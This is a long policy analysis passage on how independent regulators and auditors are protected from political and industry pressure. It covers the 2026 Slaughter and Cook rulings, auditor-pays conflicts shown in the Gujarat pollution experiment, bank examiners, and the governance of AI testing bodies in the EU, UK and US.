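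Humphrey was an odd symbol of impartial regulation. In 2026, Justice Neil Gorsuch noted that Humphrey was a former congressman who seems to have got the job mainly through party loyalty. Humphrey also had close ties to lumber companies that an FTC investigation had embarrassed. The rule meant to keep commissioners independent of the president may therefore have protected one who was already captured by the lumber industry.

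In March 2025, President Trump dismissed the FTC's two remaining Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and the lower courts ruled for her because *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) concerned the same agency and the same words in the same law. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal by six votes to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

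### Accountability and impartiality

Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, started from the Constitution's grant of "the executive Power" to one president. FTC commissioners write binding rules, decide cases inside the agency and sue companies in the government's name. Roberts held that all of this is executive power, so the commissioners are the president's subordinates and the president must be able to remove them. On this reasoning, voters know "whom to blame—and whom to fire" when the government acts badly only if the president has that power.

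Roberts added that protecting an agency from the president doesn't take it out of politics, because it then depends more on Congress. He also saw no natural limit to the other side's position, because if Congress could protect FTC commissioners, it could do the same for the heads of the Environmental Protection Agency or most of the Justice Department.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that Congress has the right to choose whether to make agencies independent. The constitution mentions no way of removing officials except impeachment, and it leaves Congress to create their offices. Congress had been creating independent commissions for about 140 years, and more than a dozen presidents had gone along with it. Sotomayor accepted that accountability is valuable, but she thought that expertise, continuity and fair treatment are valuable too, and that the elected branches should decide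 how to balance them.

She also argued that the other parts of the design depend on for-cause removal. A president who can dismiss commissioners at will can remove everyone from the other party, cut short any fixed term, and reduce a five-member commission to its chair. By the day of the ruling, the FTC was down to two members.

Roberts's argument works better for general policy than for individual cases. Voters can judge whether a president regulates business too much or too little. They are unlikely to notice that an agency dropped one investigation of a president's ally, and a second-term president will never face them again. Job security doesn't make anyone an expert, as Humphrey's career suggests, which weakens the dissent's appeal to expertise. But a commissioner with secure tenure, expert or not, has less to lose by ruling against the president's friends.

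Gorsuch agreed with the majority but worried about the result. Congress had given these agencies power to make rules and judge disputes, perhaps because it believed they would be independent, and the president now controls that power. A president would probably veto any law taking it back, so Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to recover power it gave away by simple majority.

### The exception for the Federal Reserve

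On the same day, the Supreme Court voted five to four to keep Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, in office while she contests her dismissal. In August 2025 the head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency accused Cook of mortgage fraud, which she denies, and five days later Trump dismissed her "for cause". No president had tried to fire a governor before in the central bank's 111-year history.

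The Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Cook* (2026) mainly on procedure. It held that an official with a fixed term and for-cause protection is entitled to an explanation of the evidence and a chance to answer it before losing the job. Trump's social media post, "Cook must resign, now!!!", did not meet that requirement. The Court also held that judges may review the president's reasons, mainly to determine whether the accusation shows that a governor is unfit for the post or the president just wants someone more congenial. The justices did not decide whether the mortgage allegations meet that test, and Trump may try again to remove Cook after a proper hearing.

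The majority based the Federal Reserve's special treatment on the history of earlier national banks. The First Bank of the United States, founded in 1791, and its 1816 successor managed the currency under directors who were largely free of presidential control. The majority concluded that the founders had wanted to keep monetary policy away from politicians, and that the Federal Reserve continues their practice.

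The dissenters in *Slaughter* asked why that reasoning should stop at monetary policy, since presidents may be just as tempted to interfere elsewhere. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who voted with Roberts in *Slaughter* but against him in *Cook*, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). The rulings are easier to reconcile as history than as policy, because the exception depends on what existed in the 1790s rather than on how badly an office needs independence. A regulator of a new technology will rarely have a precedent that old. Congress probably can't avoid the problem by assigning AI oversight to the Federal Reserve, because Roberts declined in a footnote to extend the *Cook* ruling to new regulatory powers with little connection to monetary policy.

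### Dismissals and empty seats in 2025 and 2026

Trump has dismissed dozens of officials who had statutory protection against removal without cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The effects began long before the ruling, because the Supreme Court let several dismissals stand while the officials were still suing. Some agencies were left with too few members to act.

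| Agency | Period without a quorum | Main work that stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Equal Employment Opportunity Commission | January to October 2025 | Changes to formal guidance on discrimination, and votes on major lawsuits |
| National Labor Relations Board | January to December 2025, except for brief periods when courts reinstated a member | Rulings on appeals in disputes between workers and employers |
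| Merit Systems Protection Board | April to October 2025 | Final rulings on appeals by federal employees |
| Federal Election Commission | From 1 May 2025 until at least early December 2026 | Fines, audits, new rules and most enforcement |

The gap at the Merit Systems Protection Board was convenient for the government. The board hears appeals from federal employees who have lost their jobs, and it could not issue final decisions during a year of mass dismissals. A board member whom Trump had removed also sued, but the day after *Slaughter* the Supreme Court refused to hear the case, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026).

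The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces the campaign finance laws, went the longest without enough members to make important decisions. It has six seats and needs four votes for any such decision. One commissioner resigned in January 2025, Trump removed another in February, and a third left at the end of April. Without the dismissal, the commission would have kept four members until the next resignation, in October. The law gives FEC commissioners no for-cause protection, but Gorsuch observed that presidents had generally treated them as independent.

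The Federal Election Commission (FEC) was left with two commissioners, both Democrats. It had lacked a quorum before, including for much of the 2020 campaign, but it had always had members from both parties, according to its inspector general (FEC OIG). Without a quorum, the commissioners could publish candidates' financial reports but could not fine anyone. The chair counted 195 pending enforcement cases in early 2026, according to NOTUS's *The FEC’s Investigation Backlog is Growing*. In April, the commission told a federal court that it could not authorise its lawyers to defend it (FEC, 2026).

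Trump nominated two Republicans to the FEC in February 2026, nine months after it lost its quorum. The Senate then took most of a year to act, a delay that a person familiar with the committee's work blamed on unfinished paperwork (NOTUS, *Trump Put the FEC on Ice*). The committee approved both nominees on party lines on 1 December (Greenwood, 2026, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*), and the full Senate was due to vote on 7 December (Greenwood, 2026, *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*). The November midterm elections therefore took place without a working campaign finance regulator. If both nominees are confirmed, the commission will have four members, and all four will have to agree before it can penalise anyone (IVN, *No Referee in the Midterms?*).

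The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, also came close to losing its quorum. In May 2025 Trump ordered it to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. In June he dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner, without giving a cause. Another member's term expired that month, and soon after the Senate confirmed that member for a new term, a third member resigned. For several months the commission had only three members, the minimum it needs to act, until the Senate confirmed a fourth in December.

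The nuclear commission kept working, but two of its members told senators that September that they might be dismissed as well. This pressure is harder to measure than a backlog of cases, because when a commissioner approves a reactor, outsiders cannot tell whether the safety analysis convinced her or she feared for her job.

### What Congress can still do within the executive branch

Congress can still set qualifications for a post and require Senate confirmation. The Congressional Research Service also suggests quorum rules, or supermajority votes that need the consent of a commissioner from the minority party. These rules would stop a president's allies from acting alone. But the president could dismiss the minority's commissioners and leave the agency unable to act, as happened at the Federal Election Commission. Such rules can prevent misuse of a regulator's powers, but they don't help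 when the president would prefer no regulation.

Whether Congress can protect lower-ranking officials from removal is uncertain. In 1886 the Supreme Court allowed Congress to limit the removal of some officials appointed by department heads, and *Slaughter* did not overrule that decision. But the majority's reasoning could apply to those officials too. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the opinion's language was "exceptionally broad" and noted that it made no exception for the civil service. A for-cause rule therefore might not protect the head of a testing office inside a department, which is where the main AI bills before Congress would put a regulator.

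A body that only investigates and reports has a better chance of staying independent of the president. Roberts wrote that an agency exercising no executive power need not be under the president's control, and cited an earlier case that treated gathering information as help for Congress. On this reasoning, Congress could probably protect an overseer that tests products and publishes the results but cannot make rules, impose fines or sue.

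Putting such a body in the executive branch would be risky, though. The Chemical Safety Board investigates accidents and issues recommendations, yet Sotomayor listed it among the agencies that the president may now control. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews government surveillance, also mostly investigates and reports. Its members had no explicit for-cause protection, and in January 2025 Trump dismissed three of them, leaving one member on a board that needs three to act.

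### The Comptroller General

The safest federal model is an office that works for Congress. The Comptroller General heads the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending and programmes and reports what it finds. Congress created the post in 1921 and has built up unusually strong protection for it:

1. When the post falls vacant, a commission of ten congressional leaders and senior committee members from both parties recommends at least three people.
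2. The president nominates someone, normally from that list, although the law doesn't strictly require it. The Senate must then confirm the nominee.
3. The Comptroller General serves a single term of 15 years.
4. Congress alone can end the term early, by impeachment or by a joint resolution after a hearing. A resolution needs a stated cause, such as permanent disability, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the president can veto it.

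Congress has never removed a Comptroller General. The post has a single long term, so many presidents never fill it and its holder cannot seek reappointment.

Gene Dodaro's term as Comptroller General ended on 29 December 2025. In his final year, he investigated whether the Trump administration was unlawfully withholding money that Congress had voted to spend, and the GAO found several violations. The administration disputed the findings, but Dodaro served his full term. Orice Williams Brown, the GAO's chief operating officer, then became acting Comptroller General.

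The rule for vacancies protected the GAO here. A president can often fill an empty executive branch post with an acting head of his own choice, but the law on such appointments excludes the GAO. If there is no deputy, the outgoing Comptroller General designates the acting head. A president who nominates nobody therefore leaves the office under someone its last head chose, possibly for years. Dodaro served as acting head from March 2008 until the Senate confirmed him in December 2010.

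This independence limits the GAO's powers under *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986). In that case, the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the Comptroller General decide on automatic spending cuts, because an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. The GAO can therefore tell Congress that an agency broke the law, but it can't punish anyone. By statute it may sue to release money that the president withholds, but that power looks doubtful now that the Court has again described the decision to sue as executive.

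The GAO also depends on Congress for money. In 2025 a House committee proposed cutting the GAO's budget by about half, but Congress kept it roughly level. An overseer built on this model could be well protected from a president but still vulnerable to a hostile majority in Congress. It would also need a new law to get access to private companies, because the GAO mostly examines government bodies and recipients of federal money.

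Even its protection from the president is not completely settled. According to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), *Slaughter* leaves open the status of agencies in the legislative branch. In May 2025 Trump dismissed the Librarian of Congress and then the Register of Copyrights, who works in the Library. The Supreme Court let the Register stay in office during her lawsuit but did not rule on her claim. The Comptroller General has a stronger case than either, because the statute lets only Congress remove the officeholder.

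### State regulators and private auditors

*Slaughter* does not affect state regulators, because it interprets the powers of the US president. States may still protect their regulators from a governor if their own constitutions allow it. For example, California's governor appoints the members of the state's utility commission to staggered six-year terms, but only the legislature can remove them, by a two-thirds vote of each chamber and for a stated cause. Unlike the Comptroller General, these commissioners can also make binding decisions. The main weakness of state regulation is that Congress can override state law. State regulators may also struggle to get information that the federal government holds.

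Private auditors are also outside the president's control, provided they don't exercise government power. In 2002 Congress set up a non-profit board to inspect and punish the firms that audit public companies. The Supreme Court treated the board's members as government officers in 2010 and struck down part of their protection from removal. A private body can examine a company and publish an opinion without raising this problem, but if Congress lets it impose penalties, courts will probably treat its members as government officers even if it is legally private. The president can't dismiss an auditor working under an ordinary contract, but the auditor usually still risks losing the client.

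## Auditors paid by the firms they audit, and the alternatives tested

In most industries, companies choose and pay their own auditors, even when the law requires the audit. A large experiment in India has tested one way to reduce the resulting conflict of interest, and the United States has tried or considered several others.

### When it pays to report a fault

Suppose an auditor finds a serious fault and cares only about money. If she reports it, she loses future fees worth V with probability q, because the client may hire someone else. If she hides it, she faces a sanction worth L with probability d, because someone may find out. Reporting costs her qV on average and hiding costs her dL, so she reports when dL is greater than qV.

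Suppose, using invented figures, that a client is worth $10 million to an auditor and has a 50% chance of dropping her if she reports a fault. If she hides the fault, she has a 10% chance of being caught and losing $40 million. Reporting costs her $5 million on average and hiding costs $4 million, so she hides it. If a public body assigned auditors and the client couldn't drop her, reporting would cost her nothing and she would report the fault.

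A government could also let the client keep choosing its auditor and raise the auditor's expected penalty for lying. With the same V and q, the auditor reports what she finds once the chance of discovery exceeds 12.5% or the sanction exceeds $50 million. Taking the choice away from the client has a weakness if nobody checks the auditor's work. An auditor with a guaranteed client gains nothing by lying, but she also gains nothing by doing the audit, and making up the results takes the least effort.

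Few auditors calculate like this. The psychologist Max Bazerman and two colleagues argued in 1997 that people deeply involved in a client's interests can't judge that client impartially even when they try. If they are right, heavier penalties would do little, because auditors don't know their reports are biased.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered highly polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the air and water, and report to the plant and the state regulator. Under the rules, an audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and it could lose its certificate for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while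 a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities. They chose 233 plants at random for the new system and left 240 under the old one. For the audits of 2009 and 2010, the new system worked as follows:

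1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff of independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

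Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at some plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

Under the old system, auditors often reported falsely low pollution. For airborne particles, they reported 93% of plants within the legal limit, including 73% in a narrow band just below it, but repeat checks found 59% of plants over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

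Under the new system, such false readings were about 80% less common. Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the plants with assigned auditors, so the improvement can't be due to more honest firms signing up for the experiment. But false reporting didn't stop. Assigned auditors still put 39% of particle readings in the band just below the limit, while the repeat checks found only 14% there.

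About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A few plants under the old system had extremely high readings, and capping the most extreme values cuts the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues thought the high readings were genuine, because those plants had long records of violations.

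Nearly all the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Honest audits probably had this effect because the regulator was much more likely to act against extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off power and water in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over a limit, but in more than 70% where pollution was over ten times the limit.

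### Which part of the reform worked

The researchers introduced the changes as a package because 473 plants were too few to test each one separately. The parts also depend on one another. Central payment does little if plants can still choose lenient auditors. Random assignment also requires a fee that covers the work, and higher pay without checks would only raise auditors' income. In the formula, random assignment brings q close to zero and the repeat checks raise d. The formula leaves out the bonus, which rewards accuracy.

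Two comparisons suggest that bonuses and checks on auditors' readings helped. When bonus pay began in the second year, reported pollution at the plants under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. Auditors who had recently had a reading checked also became more accurate at plants under the old system, where the client still chose and paid them. Neither comparison was randomised, so both are weaker evidence than the main result, and neither shows how much assignment achieved by itself.

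The experiment also did not test having an official choose the auditors. Favouritism and lobbying cannot affect a lottery's draw, although someone still has to decide which firms may enter. An official with discretion might assign lenient auditors to friends.

Pollution is also unusually easy to check, because a second team can repeat a chimney reading within days and compare the results. Checking an opinion on a bank's loans or the safety of a complex product takes longer, and two competent specialists may disagree. Duflo and colleagues suggested assigning auditors for more than a year where they need time to learn a client's business. That seems sensible, but it would also give the auditor and the client more time to become close.

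Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software assigns the auditors so that neither they nor officials can influence the choice, and industry pays a fixed cost. India's national government issued similar rules in August 2025. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that the rules also bar auditors from projects in which they have financial, professional or family interests. At the end of 2025, the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change was still selecting an agency to run the system.

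### Credit ratings and the assignment board

Under the issuer-pays model, the seller of a bond hires the agency that rates it. This model did the most damage in structured finance, where bonds are backed by bundles of mortgages or other loans. Before the 2008 crisis, banks selling these bonds could approach several agencies and hire the one offering the best rating. The Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies* lists this "ratings shopping" among the possible causes of inflated ratings, and notes that three firms earn 91% of the industry's revenue.

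Some evidence links the inflation to fees. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake, as the formula predicts when V is larger.

In 2010 Senator Al Franken proposed a board that would assign rating agencies to new structured finance products, so that the seller could no longer choose. The Senate approved the idea, but the final Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform after the crisis, weakened it. The Act required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, to study the question first. The SEC then had to set up an assignment system unless it found that an alternative would better serve the public and investors, according to Chapman and Cutler's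 *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)*.

The SEC staff's December 2012 report, as Orrick summarised it, compared an assignment system with changing an existing programme that encourages agencies to rate products without being hired, and with paying agencies differently. The staff didn't choose among the three options and recommended a roundtable. The SEC held it in May 2013 (SEC's *Credit Ratings Roundtable*) but never created the board. House Financial Services Committee Democrats' draft *Commercial Credit Rating Reform Act* (2022) would have extended assignment to ordinary corporate bonds, but it did not become law.

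Assignment guarantees agencies work, which gives them less reason to improve, and investors might treat a rating from an officially chosen agency as a government endorsement. The board could also have conflicts of interest, since investors lose money when an agency downgrades a bond they already hold. Gujarat dealt with the first problem by paying for accuracy, which was possible because the repeat checks took days. A bond with an inflated rating may take years to default. An assignment board might therefore remove the reason to flatter clients (bringing q down to zero) but still give agencies little reason to do careful work (leaving d very low).

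These objections explain why the SEC might have preferred another option, but it didn't adopt any replacement for the issuer-pays model. The main reason seems to be that Congress required a decision without setting a deadline, so those who liked the existing system could keep it by prolonging the discussion. Plans to license private AI verifiers raise the same question of whether a company should choose its own verifier.

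### The board that oversees accounting firms

For company accounts, Congress let clients keep choosing their auditors but tried to make false reports riskier. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body. The Supreme Court reduced its members' protection from removal in 2010. The PCAOB sets standards for audits, and its inspections and fines raise d and L in the formula.

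The Act also lowers q a little. A committee of directors from outside management must now hire the auditor, so executives can't on their own dismiss one who has caught them cheating. Three former SEC chairmen also wanted to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea.

The SEC appoints the PCAOB's five members to staggered five-year terms, after consulting the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve. Exactly two members must be accountants, and an accountant may chair the board only after at least five years out of practice. Most of the board's money comes from a levy on listed companies and brokers, so it doesn't depend on the audit firms for its budget. These rules protect the board fairly well from the accounting profession's influence.

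They protect it much less from politicians. Since the 2010 ruling, the SEC has been able to dismiss members at will, and new SEC leaders have done so. In 2017, during President Trump's first term, the SEC replaced all five members. In 2021, under President Biden, it dismissed the chair and by the end of the year had replaced all but one member.

The SEC replaced board members again in Trump's second term. SEC chair Paul Atkins pushed out the board's chair, Erica Williams, in July 2025, and on 30 January 2026 the SEC named a new chair and three other new members (Ho 2026, *SEC Names New PCAOB Chairman and Board Members, Marking Leadership Shift*). Only George Botic, who had been acting chair, stayed on. One of the new members, Steven Laughton, received a term ending in October 2026, less than nine months later (JD Supra, *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*).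 The House of Representatives had voted in 2025 to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped that provision.

The PCAOB's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, retired in 2019 after 40 years at EY, one of the largest firms the board inspects (Journal of Accountancy, *Change at the top*). Another new member, Mark Calabria, came from the White House budget office (Ho (2026), *PCAOB Welcomes New Chair, Board Members Amid Historic Pay Cuts*). Neither background proves capture. Few people outside the big firms have run a large audit, and Logothetis had been out of practice for longer than the law requires. A better test of capture would be whether the board inspects EY less strictly than EY's rivals.

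Staggered terms do little to protect members of the board that oversees auditors, because the SEC can end any term early, and after *Slaughter* the president can probably dismiss SEC commissioners at will too. The board therefore has very little protection from the White House, although an auditor who reports a fault today has some protection from executives.

### State and federal examiners at the same banks

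Anthropic has compared the METR staff working inside it to bank examiners, who are public employees. Banks don't choose their individual examiners, some of whom work for state governments and others for the federal government. Many American banks have state charters, and since the mid-1990s state and federal examiners have taken turns at most of the healthy ones, visiting every 12 or 18 months. Both apply the same rules and rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5. Because the schedule is fixed in advance, researchers can compare how state and federal examiners treat the same bank.

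*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013; final version in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2014) compared federal and state examiners' bank ratings from 1996 to 2010. Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades, and 69% of those that took a bank to a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades. A typical bank's rating therefore tended to worsen after a federal visit and partly recover after a state one.

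What happened to the banks afterwards suggests that state examiners were too soft, rather than federal examiners too harsh. Banks that federal examiners had rated much more severely than state examiners were more likely to get into serious trouble later. An increase of one standard deviation in that gap was associated with about a 40% higher likelihood of trouble, even after allowing for the bank's past ratings. States with more lenient examiners also had more bank failures. These are correlations, and some banks may have been weak in ways that the data don't capture. But the researchers found no sign that banks made fewer new loans after federal visits, which is the harm one would expect from excessive strictness.

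The rotation also weakened the stricter examiner. Before it began, state and federal examiners both oversaw these banks in every cycle. Once they alternated, the banks' ratings improved and their capital fell slightly, compared with similar banks whose oversight hadn't changed. The reform reduced paperwork, but problems could go unaddressed until the next federal visit.

### Why state examiners were softer

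Concern for the local economy had the largest measured effect. When a state's unemployment was one standard deviation higher, the gap between its examiners' ratings and those of federal examiners was about 50% wider. A state official may reasonably fear that a tough rating will close a local bank and put people out of work, but weak banks most need correcting during a recession. The gap was smaller in states that spent more on training or had more experienced examiners.

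Fees may also make state examiners more lenient. State agencies charge banks for supervision, while the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) don't charge for these examinations. State examiners were especially lenient with large banks, which pay the highest fees. But Agarwal and colleagues had no data on the fees themselves, and this leniency could also arise because large banks employ more local people and are harder to examine.

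Large banks can also switch regulators more easily, by changing their charter, so a public overseer risks losing a bank somewhat like a private auditor risks losing a client. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision after its previous regulators had become more critical of its property appraisals and some of its loans. The same office supervised Washington Mutual, whose collapse in 2008 was the largest bank failure in U.S. history. Congressional investigators blamed much of that failure on delays caused by inconsistent oversight from the office and the FDIC. Congress abolished the office in 2010.

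### Later jobs in industry

An examiner who hopes to work for a bank might go easy on it, or she might be strict to show that she understands the rules and is worth hiring. Agarwal and colleagues looked for the first pattern by collecting the online CVs of former state examiners. They found that states whose examiners more often moved into finance were less lenient, perhaps because those states had better examiners.

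In the first version of the study, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) said that industry capture explained some of the differences between states. In the 2013 version, they used more measures and found no support for corruption or the revolving door as explanations. This change is a reason to be cautious about both results. A statewide average also can't show whether an examiner favoured the particular bank that later hired her.

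Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, traced the careers of state and federal regulators. More of them left for private jobs both during booms and when regulators were punishing banks more often. Banks therefore seem to want people who can explain strict rules to them. If banks mainly rewarded leniency with jobs, departures should fall when enforcement is strict. In 2015 Ed deHaan and three colleagues reached a similar conclusion about SEC lawyers. Those who later joined law firms that defend clients against the SEC had generally pursued their cases more aggressively.

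The clearest evidence of harm comes from studies that match individuals with the firms that later hired them. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to their future employers, and that much of this leniency extended to other firms they might have hoped to join. Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia (2016) found that credit analysts who went to work for companies they had rated had inflated those companies' ratings before moving, but not the ratings of other companies they covered.

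A former overseer can also share confidential information with a new employer. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, partly because former PCAOB employees it had hired told it which of its audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG staff had used that information to revise their work on some of those audits.

The two groups of studies are compatible, because expecting to work somewhere in an industry may encourage people to learn their job well, while expecting an offer from a particular firm gives them a reason to favour it. A cooling-off rule should therefore cover at least the firms a person has recently overseen. American law already bars senior federal bank examiners from working for a bank for a year if they had lead responsibility for examining it. Banning overseers from the whole industry would be easier to enforce and would cover other firms they hoped to join,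 but it would probably deter many capable people of the kind that states with strict examiners managed to recruit.

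## AI regulators chosen by the executive: Brussels and Washington

The public bodies that examine frontier AI are new, and in both Brussels and Washington the executive picks the people who run them. American bank examiners, by contrast, work for agencies with their own statutes and long experience. The European Commission has strong legal powers over AI models, but the head of its AI Office has no protected term. The American testing centre can't order a company to do anything. When the US government wanted two of Anthropic's models off the market that June, it used export controls.

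### The AI Office inside the Commission

The AI Office is a directorate in the Commission's digital policy department, not a separate legal body. Its first head, Lucilla Sioli, was already a senior Commission official when she took over in 2024. The Commission appoints its own directors, without a vote in the European Parliament or among the member states. EU staff law lets the Commission transfer an official to another post of the same grade "in the interest of the service", and retire a senior official early on the same ground. A head who fell out with the commissioners could lose the post, but would probably still have a job in Brussels.

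The EU's AI Act gives the powers over general-purpose models to the European Commission, which uses them through its AI Office. The Commission can demand documents, test models, hire outside experts, order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's sale and fine developers. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fines.

The Commission is better protected from political pressure than an ordinary government department. It has 27 members, one from each EU country, who take decisions collectively and may not accept instructions from any government. The European Parliament can dismiss them only as a group, by a two-thirds vote. A government that wanted to stop an AI investigation would have to persuade many people who don't work for it.

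A bigger problem is that the Commission also promotes European AI companies and negotiates trade with the United States, where most frontier developers are based. In September 2025, according to press reports, the EU's trade commissioner held up an antitrust fine on Google because of tariff talks with Washington. The Commission announced the €2.95 billion fine a few days later. The talks seem only to have delayed the fine, but it was almost ready and journalists knew about it. A decision not to open an AI investigation would attract much less attention.

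In its 2023 negotiating position, the Parliament proposed an AI Office that would be an independent EU body with its own legal personality, but the final law left the Office inside the Commission.

### The scientific panel

The Commission also chooses the AI Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Under rules the Commission adopted in March 2025, the panel has up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. They must have relevant expertise and be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. They may not take instructions from anyone, and each publishes a declaration of interests.

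The panel advises the Office and can send it a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the legal criteria for "systemic risk", which bring stricter duties. For example, if some members suspect that a newly released model makes it much easier to attack power grids, the panel can ask the Commission to obtain documents from the developer, and can then send the Office a reasoned alert. The Office can respond by opening an evaluation, but it does not have to.

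An alert is therefore only a warning, but it makes inaction riskier for the Commission. If the model later caused harm, officials would have to explain why they had ignored their own experts.

The weak point in the panel's design is reappointment. The Commission decides who gets a second term, and it may not want to reappoint someone whose alerts it found inconvenient. Members work part-time and don't depend on the job for a living, so a single longer term would remove the problem with little downside. The conflict-of-interest rule is harder to improve. It excludes developers' current employees, who know the most about how companies train frontier models. A looser rule would bring in more knowledge, but also people whose employers have a stake in the alerts.

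### What EU law demands of data protection authorities

EU law requires data protection regulators to be much more independent. The Charter of Fundamental Rights requires an independent authority, and the General Data Protection Regulation specifies how that independence is protected. Members of a national authority serve for at least four years, and their government can dismiss them only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions for the job. They take no instructions, and the authority has its own staff and a separate public budget.

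The Court of Justice has applied these requirements, and the similar ones that preceded them, strictly:

- In 2010 it ruled against Germany because regional governments supervised the authorities that checked private companies. The mere risk of political influence was enough, and nobody had to prove that a government had used it.
- In 2012 it ruled against Austria, whose authority was legally free from instructions. But the official who managed its daily work belonged to the federal civil service and had a superior there, and its staff worked for the Federal Chancellery.
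- In 2014 it ruled against Hungary for creating a new authority and using the change to end the old supervisor's six-year term early.

A data protection authority organised like the AI Office would fail this test. The Austrian case is the closest comparison because the AI Office's head and staff also work for the institution whose political leaders may want a particular result.

Two reasons support treating the AI Office differently from data protection authorities. First, data protection authorities supervise governments as well as companies, so a government that controlled one would be supervising itself, whereas the AI Office mostly supervises companies. Second, EU case law limits how much discretion lawmakers can give agencies outside the Commission, which makes an independent AI regulator harder to create at EU level than in a member state. The first reason is weaker than it looks, because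 the Commission can have an interest in which companies succeed even if it doesn't own an AI model. The Court's reasoning in the German case, that officials may adjust their decisions in advance to please those above them, also applies to the AI Office.

Strong rules on tenure don't determine who gets the job, though. In 2025 the Irish government appointed Niamh Sweeney, a former lobbyist for Meta, as one of three commissioners at its data protection authority, which is the lead EU regulator for Meta's handling of personal data. Sweeney may prove strict, but the rules that protect commissioners from dismissal also apply to one who favours a former employer.

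The EU has also tried joint appointment. The Parliament and the member states' governments together choose the European Data Protection Supervisor, who checks how the Commission and other EU bodies use personal data. The supervisor serves five years, and only the Court of Justice can remove them. When the term ended in December 2024, the Parliament's committee preferred a Commission official and the governments preferred the incumbent, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who stayed on while they disagreed. The head of an AI regulator chosen this way would owe less to the Commission, but the first appointment might take a long time.

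### Testing bodies without a statute

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the government's science and technology department. Ministers created it in 2023 and changed its name and focus in 2025, without legislation in either case. It cannot make a company hand over a model, so its access depends on agreements with developers. It has recruited well, but a future minister could shrink it, redirect it or replace its leaders without a new law.

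The American centre, usually called CAISI, shows how quickly that can happen. Its director was dismissed in April 2026, and the next, Chris Fall, resigned in July. The head of the parent institute has run the centre since then, on top of his own job. No law fixes the director's term or requires Senate approval, so a new Secretary of Commerce can replace the director at any time.

This turnover matters even if nobody has tried to influence a finding. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, considers a proposal to make developers wait for government tests before a release. It points out that such a requirement is binding only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every new frontier model. A centre with a part-time head and $10 million a year would either delay releases or approve them without adequate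 testing.

In June, a House committee approved a bill to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill requires the Secretary, acting through an under secretary, to appoint a suitably experienced director within three months (House Science Committee, 2026). That would make it harder to leave the post empty or close the centre quietly, but the Secretary would still choose the director.

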